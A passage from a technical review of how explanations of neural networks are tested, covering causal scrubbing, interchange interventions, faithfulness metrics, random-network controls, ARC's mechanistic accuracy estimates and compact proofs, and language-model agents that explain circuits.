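The output is now 2 instead of 1. Over all four inputs, scrubbing preserves the exact output only two thirds of the time, because the hypothesis assigns u the same value for one 1 and two 1s, but the network's activations for them differ. If we relabel u as "the number of 1s", we can only swap its activation between 01 and 10, and the output never changes. The result also depends on how we score outputs. If we count any output of at least 0.5 as "odd", the original hypothesis also passes every time.

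Redwood Research tested hypotheses about how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance. It swapped activations that each hypothesis treated as interchangeable, then measured how much of the model's performance remained. When the hypothesis specified only which three heads inform the output, 93% remained. Adding claims about what those heads read allowed more swaps, and the figure fell to 72%.

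*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, using web text where repetition was likely to help. The account preserved only 35% of performance, and adding further paths raised this to 86%. The paper reports that these heads use information from many paths besides the previous-token heads and the token embeddings. The standard account therefore describes a real mechanism but misses much of what the heads do on web text.

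A score like 72% is hard to judge. One of the method's authors later said they had been wrong to think they understood these percentages, and proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. The same author said the low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong or incomplete hypothesis. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a case where the network computes 1/x as an intermediate step but the hypothesis says it stores x. For positive numbers, any two inputs that agree on x also agree on 1/x, so the swaps change nothing. There is also nothing to swap if no other input in the dataset shares the property the hypothesis names.

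### Causal abstraction

Scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact. Causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this framework into a general theory. The researcher runs the proposed algorithm on a base input, but gives one of its variables the value it has on a source input. They then make the matching swap in the network and check whether the two outputs agree. The share of swaps for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

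In the parity network, suppose the base input is 10 and we replace v's value with its value on input 11. The hypothesis "at least one 1, but not both" now predicts "even", because its "at least one" and "both" conditions are true. The network outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which also counts as "even" because it is below 0.5. Four base inputs, four sources and two units give 32 possible swaps. The hypothesis matches the network on all 32 if we compare only the labels "odd" and "even", but on just 20 if we compare exact numbers. The counting account, in which the network subtracts 2 when both digits are 1, matches on all 32 either way, so only the exact comparison distinguishes the two accounts.

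*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. But scrubbing has the advantage of testing a whole explanation at once, because it intervenes on every connection in the network, as Geiger and colleagues point out.

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so no single unit can be swapped. Researchers instead use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden vector h in new coordinates. They copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from φ(h) on the source input, keep the others from the base input, and convert back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The original version of this method uses a rotation for φ, as Csordás and colleagues did with their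 GRUs.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, the researcher must also assign each one its own separate block of the network.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can check these tests on networks whose algorithm they already know. In a transformer compiled with Tracr, the RASP program determines what every head and MLP layer does. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, contains transformers made by a process closer to ordinary training. They were trained so that swapping activations inside them has the effects expected from a chosen algorithm, while parts outside the intended circuit don't affect the output.

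Even when the correct circuit is known, it may need to be converted to a different form. InterpBench specifies its circuits as sets of components, but Geng and colleagues needed sets of connections. For one task, copying the listed connections gave a circuit with 30 connections, but reproducing the original computation required 587.

These circuits also match the full model unusually closely. The ten that Geng and colleagues used gave the same answers as the full model on 97% to 100% of held-out tests. Among circuits that researchers had found by hand in ordinary trained models, the one for the name task reached 99%, but one for completing Python documentation reached 34%. Several automated methods found circuits of the same size that did better on the documentation task.

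*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) provides statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it has any unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while discovered ones varied. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the published circuits made little difference. The Python documentation circuit passed the test for unnecessary parts, but its 34% agreement suggests that it lacks necessary ones. Success on a compiled or semi-synthetic model is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, and only weak evidence that it will work on a language model.

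### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits of the same size sometimes scores higher on faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. To judge which circuit was better, they used another 100 prompts and usually counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the predicted year came after the start year.

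The researchers first edited known circuits by swapping some of their parts for parts outside the circuit. On the greater-than task, the worse of two edited circuits received the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts (resampling), and in 53.4% when they used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was about 26 percentage points lower on the measure used to judge which circuit was better.

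The problem also affects circuits found by automated searches. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness, across four tasks in ordinary trained models. Edge-SP, like edge pruning, learns which edges to keep.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
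| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resampling, the errors were frequent but usually small. The preferred circuit was worse by one or two percentage points on average, or roughly one or two of the 100 test prompts. Error rates were similar when circuits were scored by logit difference or probability difference instead. On InterpBench, error rates under resampling were lower for three of the four methods, so a benchmark like it can make faithfulness look more reliable than it is.

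Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, on new prompts as well. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming signals was enough.

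This is good evidence that context matters, but the 100 pairs were not a random sample, and the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. The restored signals may also have supplied information that a circuit couldn't compute itself.

The yardstick has a similar weakness. A circuit cannot run in isolation, so Geng and colleagues measured its answers with resampled activations in the rest of the model, which favours circuits that tolerate resampling well. The high error rates for zeros show that scores under zeros often conflict with behaviour under resampling. They don't show which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering that mechanism. An analyst choosing between circuits with similar scores should therefore repeat the comparison with more than one kind of replacement.

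### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is parity for two digits. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

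They also started from the algorithm instead of the circuit. They tested only two of the 56 possible algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The unit u in the parity network shows one source of this freedom. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, its values are 0, 1, 1 and 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, u means "at least one digit is 1", and with a threshold between 1 and 2, it means "both digits are 1". Checking how the rest of the network uses u can rule out some readings, but several may remain.

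When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't solve the problem, though training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

These counts include copies of the same algorithm in different neurons, so they overstate how many different algorithms fit. The networks were also tiny and did not process sequences. Exhaustive counting is impossible in a language model. Training on many tasks might narrow the options there, but nobody has shown that it does. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a model, since several explanations can serve that purpose. It matters much more if the claim is that a network uses one particular algorithm.

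### Maps that create the mechanism

Researchers also have freedom in choosing the alignment map, which matches the network's hidden vectors to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that each input produces a distinct hidden vector at every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden vector that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify which inputs the vectors came from and make every swap produce the output that the algorithm predicts, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

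The proof doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real models. They used the name task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the trained model.

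That result suggests allowing only linear maps, but doing so assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Small GRUs that use onion codes don't, so an analyst who insists on linear maps could reject a correct account of such a network.

Linear maps can also create a mechanism that the network doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the ones digits carry. If the base input is 27 + 64 and the source input is 18 + 11, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

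Here is how a map could produce that answer in a network that doesn't use the variable. Suppose the hidden state contains a number p, which is 1 if the digits carry and −1 if they don't, but which nothing later reads. Another number, q, is normally 0, and the network adds it to its answer. The map replaces q with r = q − 5p:

1. On the base input, p = 1 and q = 0, so r = −5.
2. We copy p = −1 from the source and keep r = −5.
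3. Converting back gives q = r + 5p = −10, so the network answers 81.

The swap works for every pair of inputs, although p has no influence on the network's normal answers. With 3 in place of 5, the same method would support an absurd algorithm in which a carry is worth 6. The researchers found that the carry signal in Llama could be linked to changes other than 10. In another model, Pythia-1b, they trained a map that supported a rule English doesn't follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

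Rotations failed to find the carry variable in Llama, while a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. But removing the two dimensions that the map found only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but this is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the dimensions the map found.

They also plotted the inputs in the two dimensions. In the spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For a real feature, the subject's grammatical number, singular and plural inputs each already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

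### Random networks and other comparisons

Like these maps, other interpretability methods can seem to succeed on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. In a similar demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. Other studies have found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random transformers.

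The paper recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network scores higher than nearly all of them. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The size of the gap also matters. If a probe scores 72% on the trained network and up to 70% on the random copies, the result may be statistically significant, but training has added little to what the probe can read.

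Reinitialising only one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method can fit anything. Some controls need no more than a single run of the model. The paper describes them as a low bar, because beating a random network doesn't rule out a rival explanation of the trained one. To rule out rivals, researchers need interventions for which the explanations predict different outputs. If several explanations still fit the results, the paper advises reporting all of them.

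In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an algorithm without choosing a description of it. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. If the two models share an algorithm, each model's activations should on average be at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants. A score of 1 means the comparison cannot distinguish the models, and 0 means it always can.

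They calibrated the test on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its elements. They compiled each program into a transformer and used InterpBench's training technique to make 100 variants of it. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

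On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. An analyst who studies a small Pythia model therefore has some reason to apply the result to a larger one. But the method requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and a high score doesn't show that anyone's description of the shared algorithm is correct.

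### A checklist for published claims

1. **Claim:** Identify whether the researchers claim to have found the parts involved, what those parts compute or the whole algorithm, and for which inputs.
2. **Replacement:** Check whether the result holds when they replace activations with resampled values as well as with averages or zeros.
3. **Predictions:** Look for interventions that should change the output in a specific way, and for errors that the researchers predicted from the mechanism before observing them.
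4. **New inputs:** Check that the tests include inputs on which plausible rival rules give different answers.
5. **Controls:** Look for the same analysis on networks with random weights, and compare the size of the effect as well as its significance.
6. **Learned maps:** Find out how flexible the map was, and whether removing the directions it found damages the behaviour.
7. **Alternatives:** Check whether the researchers searched for other circuits or algorithms that score equally well, and whether they report them.

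## Predicting a network's accuracy from its weights

The tests in the previous section require us to run a network on inputs and compare its behaviour with an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes a stricter standard, under which an explanation of a trained network is complete only if we can deduce from it how well the network performs.

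### Mechanistic estimates

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) calls such a deduction a mechanistic estimate, which has to follow from the network's structure. The usual way to find a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the correct answers, which assumes that the other inputs resemble the sample.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a crude argument from the weights predicts that a network's average output is 0. We run 100 of its 1,024 possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing we know about the network's structure links those 100 inputs to the other 924, so our prediction for the rest stays at 0. To raise the mechanistic estimate to 1, we would have to find out why the output is always 1.

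A mechanistic estimate can be poor. If a network chooses among ten options, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

The more practical measure is squared error for a given amount of computation, with sampling as the competitor. If the true accuracy is p, an estimate from N random inputs has an average squared error of

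p(1 − p) / N

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 1,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. To prevent the advice from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the method to work on average over many related questions. For a small trained network, ARC makes many copies, adds random noise to the weights of each, and averages the squared error over them.

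The second, stricter measure is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024. An event with probability 1/2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise. If we know nothing about a network that chooses between two options, each correct answer carries one bit, so 100 in a row carry 100 bits. An explanation should make those answers unsurprising, but the surprise of any coincidence we find in the weights along the way counts towards the total. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is ten bits of optimisation.

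### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most of its time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest reads two numbers and has two hidden units, u and v. ARC built an ideal version by hand:

uₜ = ReLU(xₜ − uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁)

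vₜ = ReLU(−xₜ + uₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁)

The logit for the first position is u − v, and the logit for the second is v − u.

| Inputs | (u, v) after the first | (u, v) after the second | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 2, −2 | First position |
| 5, 3 | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | −2, 2 | Second position |

After the first input, u − v equals x₁, even if x₁ is negative. The final logits are therefore x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂, so the network always picks the smaller number.

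After a rescaling that leaves its behaviour unchanged, the trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are not exactly 1 or −1. The second logit minus the first is then

a x₁ − b x₂

where a and b are positive and take different values in six wedges of the plane of possible inputs. In four wedges, comparing a with b is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₁ = x₂, where the network has to separate nearly equal numbers, so a and b must almost match. They agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. If a is larger by that amount, the network gets the inputs 1 and 1.0003 wrong.

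The network's dividing line is tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian away from x₁ = x₂, and the network errs on inputs in the two thin slivers between the lines, one on each side of the origin. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. Together the slivers span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so the network should err on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

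The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of a and b in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |

ARC considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make a and b nearly equal. That comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the number of bits depends on which alternatives we treat as equally likely, a choice ARC's researchers have called somewhat arbitrary.

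### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. ARC already considered checking every region alone inadequate for the next network. This network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries among its weights, which reduced both the computation and the surprise. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the first. They also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

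The third network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. With 432 parameters, it has too many regions to enumerate even with symmetries, so the researchers looked for units with a readable role. They found five. After rescaling and rounding, the updates are as follows, with old values on the right-hand side:

N₂ ← ReLU(N₂ + N₄)

N₄ ← ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄)

N₆ ← ReLU(N₂ − x)

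N₇ ← ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x)

N₁ ← ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x)

We can run them on the first four numbers of a sequence:

| Input | N₂ | N₄ | N₆ | N₇ | N₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

N₂ holds the largest number up to the previous step, and N₄ holds the amount by which the latest input raised it, so their sum is the running maximum (or zero, if every input so far is negative). N₇ is the running maximum minus the latest input. N₆ and N₁ are similar, but N₆ leaves out the previous input and N₁ leaves out the one before that.

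Adding the latest input, 5, back to the last row gives 7 for N₇, 7 for N₆ (which leaves out the 4), and 5 for N₁ (which leaves out the 7). A leave-one-out maximum drops only when the missing number was the largest, and it drops to the second-largest. Together, these units carry information about the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest.

ARC extended the idea to a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. But the handmade network needs 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained one cannot be a copy. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections that nobody has simplified, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to handmade ones. The rounding in the five updates also introduces errors that grow as the units become more complicated, and the analysis doesn't track them.

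ARC therefore has a partial description of the network but no good estimate of its accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that matches sampling, and it would consider this a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo networks.

### What readers found

Two readers posted partial analyses in the comments on ARC's article. The first found that the input units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% on some subsets. The first reader's analysis left ten units unexamined and didn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

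The second reader, Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore depend on the smaller numbers, which ought to be irrelevant. Removing almost any unit hurt accuracy badly. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state indicates which of the two largest numbers comes first.

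A commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then found that the set of active units follows a fairly stable pattern after a large input. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps can be combined into a single matrix. Keane analysed these matrices but did not post an accuracy estimate.

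No one seems to have succeeded on the 432-parameter network since then. When ARC announced a related contest later in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as a challenge "even for tiny models".

### Compact proofs

A mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy can be wrong. In the ARC-funded paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number. Running the network on every possible input always proves such a bound. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a great deal of computation. If we understand the network, we should be able to prove a similar bound with much less computation.

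Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so 40 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 38.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. The table gives averages for four of them. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the account is right.

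| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The second proof uses the fact that attention averages the numbers it reads. If the network is right on every simplified input made from the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right when the input mixes several others. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so it only has to check the worst case among all sufficiently small numbers. This cuts the computation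 by another factor of 16, but the guaranteed accuracy falls by 25 points.

The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a logit is the sum of two terms, y and −y, where y is either 5 or −5. The sum is always 0, but a proof that bounds each term separately has to allow for −5 from both, or −10 in total. Gross and colleagues reduced such losses by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the worst case. Without this step, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%.

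Small errors across several matrices are harder to control. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and the product is almost entirely a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". Replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. Replacing each matrix with its own main pattern would further reduce the computation the proof needs, but the proof would then have to assume that all the small parts left out combine in the most damaging way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. As a rough comparison, 100 independent errors of 0.01 usually add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1.

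The shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports a link between understanding and proof length. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern. Both findings are correlations within one toy task.

### Later proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade any causal explanation by how short the resulting proof is and how tight a bound it gives. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to the networks that some researchers had explained by matrix multiplication and others by cosets. It proposed a new explanation, which gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than either earlier one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the MLP layer in modular-addition networks. Earlier work had either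 left this layer unexplained or listed its output for every input, which compresses nothing.

All these proofs required a person to understand the network first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. The proof treats each MLP neuron as though only its strongest feature mattered and counts the influence of all other features as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the input a neuron receives from features. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The method gives a useful bound for a single MLP layer, but the bounds for a whole language model, even one with 33 million parameters, are still too loose to guarantee anything.

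### Assuming independence instead of the worst case

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which is ARC's approach. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) tried this on a similar transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. Without running the network, the method follows the distribution of each quantity from the weights to the output, summarised by ten averages, and treats quantities as independent where their relationship is too complicated to compute. In about three seconds, it predicted that the network would give the correct answer an average probability of 0.99992, compared with a true figure of 0.99990.

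That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any argument that the network works would give an estimate near 1. Wu therefore added noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network, which lowered their accuracy by varying amounts. The estimates broadly followed the copies' true accuracies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu didn't complete the surprise accounting and suspected that the argument would exceed its budget.

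ARC has since moved to networks with random weights, as a first step towards trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* predicts the average output of an MLP, a network made only of MLP layers, by passing means, variances and higher-order statistics from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It relies on the activations being close to normally distributed, and training can create the kinds of departure from normality that it ignores. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

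Depth is also a problem. The first phase of ARC's contest used random networks with 32 layers, and sampling with carefully chosen inputs remained the best published approach. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports one team's calculation that even a perfected version of the standard formula method would have come only about fifth. jamesrahenry's own measurements suggest that formulas do better on wider and shallower networks. The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, moved in that direction, using networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

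### Whether the standard asks too much

An explanation can be useful without yielding an accuracy estimate. The account of the Sokoban network left 21 channels unexplained, but it led researchers to a change that let the network solve larger levels. Someone who wants to know whether a language model plans its rhymes, or which heads copy a name, doesn't need to deduce the model's overall accuracy. An explanation that passed ARC's test might not help them either, because it could be as long and unreadable as the weights.

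ARC accepts the last point. It wants an algorithm to use the explanation, and expects that people will not be able to fully understand trained networks. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". For practical purposes, it judges estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computation, and puts less emphasis on full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting.

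Its main argument for accurate estimates is that sampling fails on rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. An explanation that describes ordinary behaviour well could still give a badly wrong estimate of the risk if it misses one route to the catastrophe.

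This is a good argument for the standard where the aim is assurance about rare failures, but it does not answer the objection where the aim is to explain or repair a particular behaviour. Even for rare failures, there is little evidence that the approach works on trained networks. Hilton (2025) reports in *Low probability estimation* that, in tests on transformers with one to four layers, estimates from the model's internals beat plain random sampling but not the best black-box methods. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director estimates that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

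## The labour involved, its automation and the case for continuing

AI agents already do some of the work of reverse-engineering networks, though they are much better at some steps than at others. Whether a complete account of a large model is a realistic goal depends partly on how much of this work they can do. The main research groups disagree about that goal, and two have recently moved away from it.

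### Where the time goes

Researchers rarely publish how many hours an analysis took. When Anthropic announced its attribution graphs in March 2025, it estimated that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their attempts, so if each attempt took three hours, each explained prompt would take about 12 hours.

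Broader projects take much longer. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons and circuits before publishing the case for native neurons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do work aimed at practical safety problems.

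Locating the parts of a network behind a behaviour now takes little labour, because methods such as edge attribution patching and ACDC can run unattended. A person still has to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and decide how to score the answers.

The search produces a list of parts. Someone then has to work out what each part does and test that description, which can require a different experiment for each kind of part, as it did for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. This work grows with the size of the circuit, and researchers now want agents to do it.

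### An agent that explains circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. The researchers took 84 small transformers with known algorithms from InterpBench and gave the agent the location of each circuit, so it only had to explain the components. The circuits contain 163 components (attention heads or MLP layers), with about two per circuit on average and ten in the largest. The researchers used the program behind each model to give every component one of five role labels and a short description.

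One of the transformers reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results. The agent, called HyVE, would analyse the MLP layer like this:

1. **Observe.** It writes and runs code to record activations, and finds that the size of the layer's output differs between "x" and other tokens.
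2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes that the layer detects whether a token is "x".
3. **Validate.** It swaps the layer's activations between "x" and other tokens. If the hypothesis is right, giving "c" the activation of an "x" should change the outputs to 1, 1 and 2/3.
4. **Revise.** If the test refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another, up to a limit of three.

The agent then chooses a role label for each component and describes the task that the whole circuit performs. It doesn't see the list of labels until this point, so they can't influence its hypotheses. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

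| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents' scores on role labels make them look better than they are. The researchers labelled 72 of the 163 components "mapper", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. Qwen labelled two thirds of the components correctly but described them poorly.

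The description score is more informative. Two language models judged each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower judgement. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 68 descriptions. The best agent averaged only 0.59, so many of its descriptions were at least partly wrong, even though the circuits were much simpler than those in a language model.

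### Why validation was the weak step

Khan and colleagues examined the agents' work on 17 components in detail. The three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. Plans for testing the hypotheses rated lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude.

A typical bad plan tested only part of the hypothesis. In a task about spotting spam keywords, one agent proposed that an MLP layer combined information from earlier tokens to recognise spam at particular positions, but the layer actually detected each keyword separately. The agent planned to patch the layer at spam words, ablate one neuron and look for a fall in performance. The layer matters under both accounts, so performance would probably fall either way and the test could not expose the mistake.

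Coding errors also caused good plans to fail. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs ended in an error. Claude wrote reliable code but designed weaker tests. Many errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as using arrays of the wrong shape or forgetting that a start marker shifts every position by one. After five failed attempts at running code, the agent had to reach a verdict on the evidence it had. If it ran out of hypotheses, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation.

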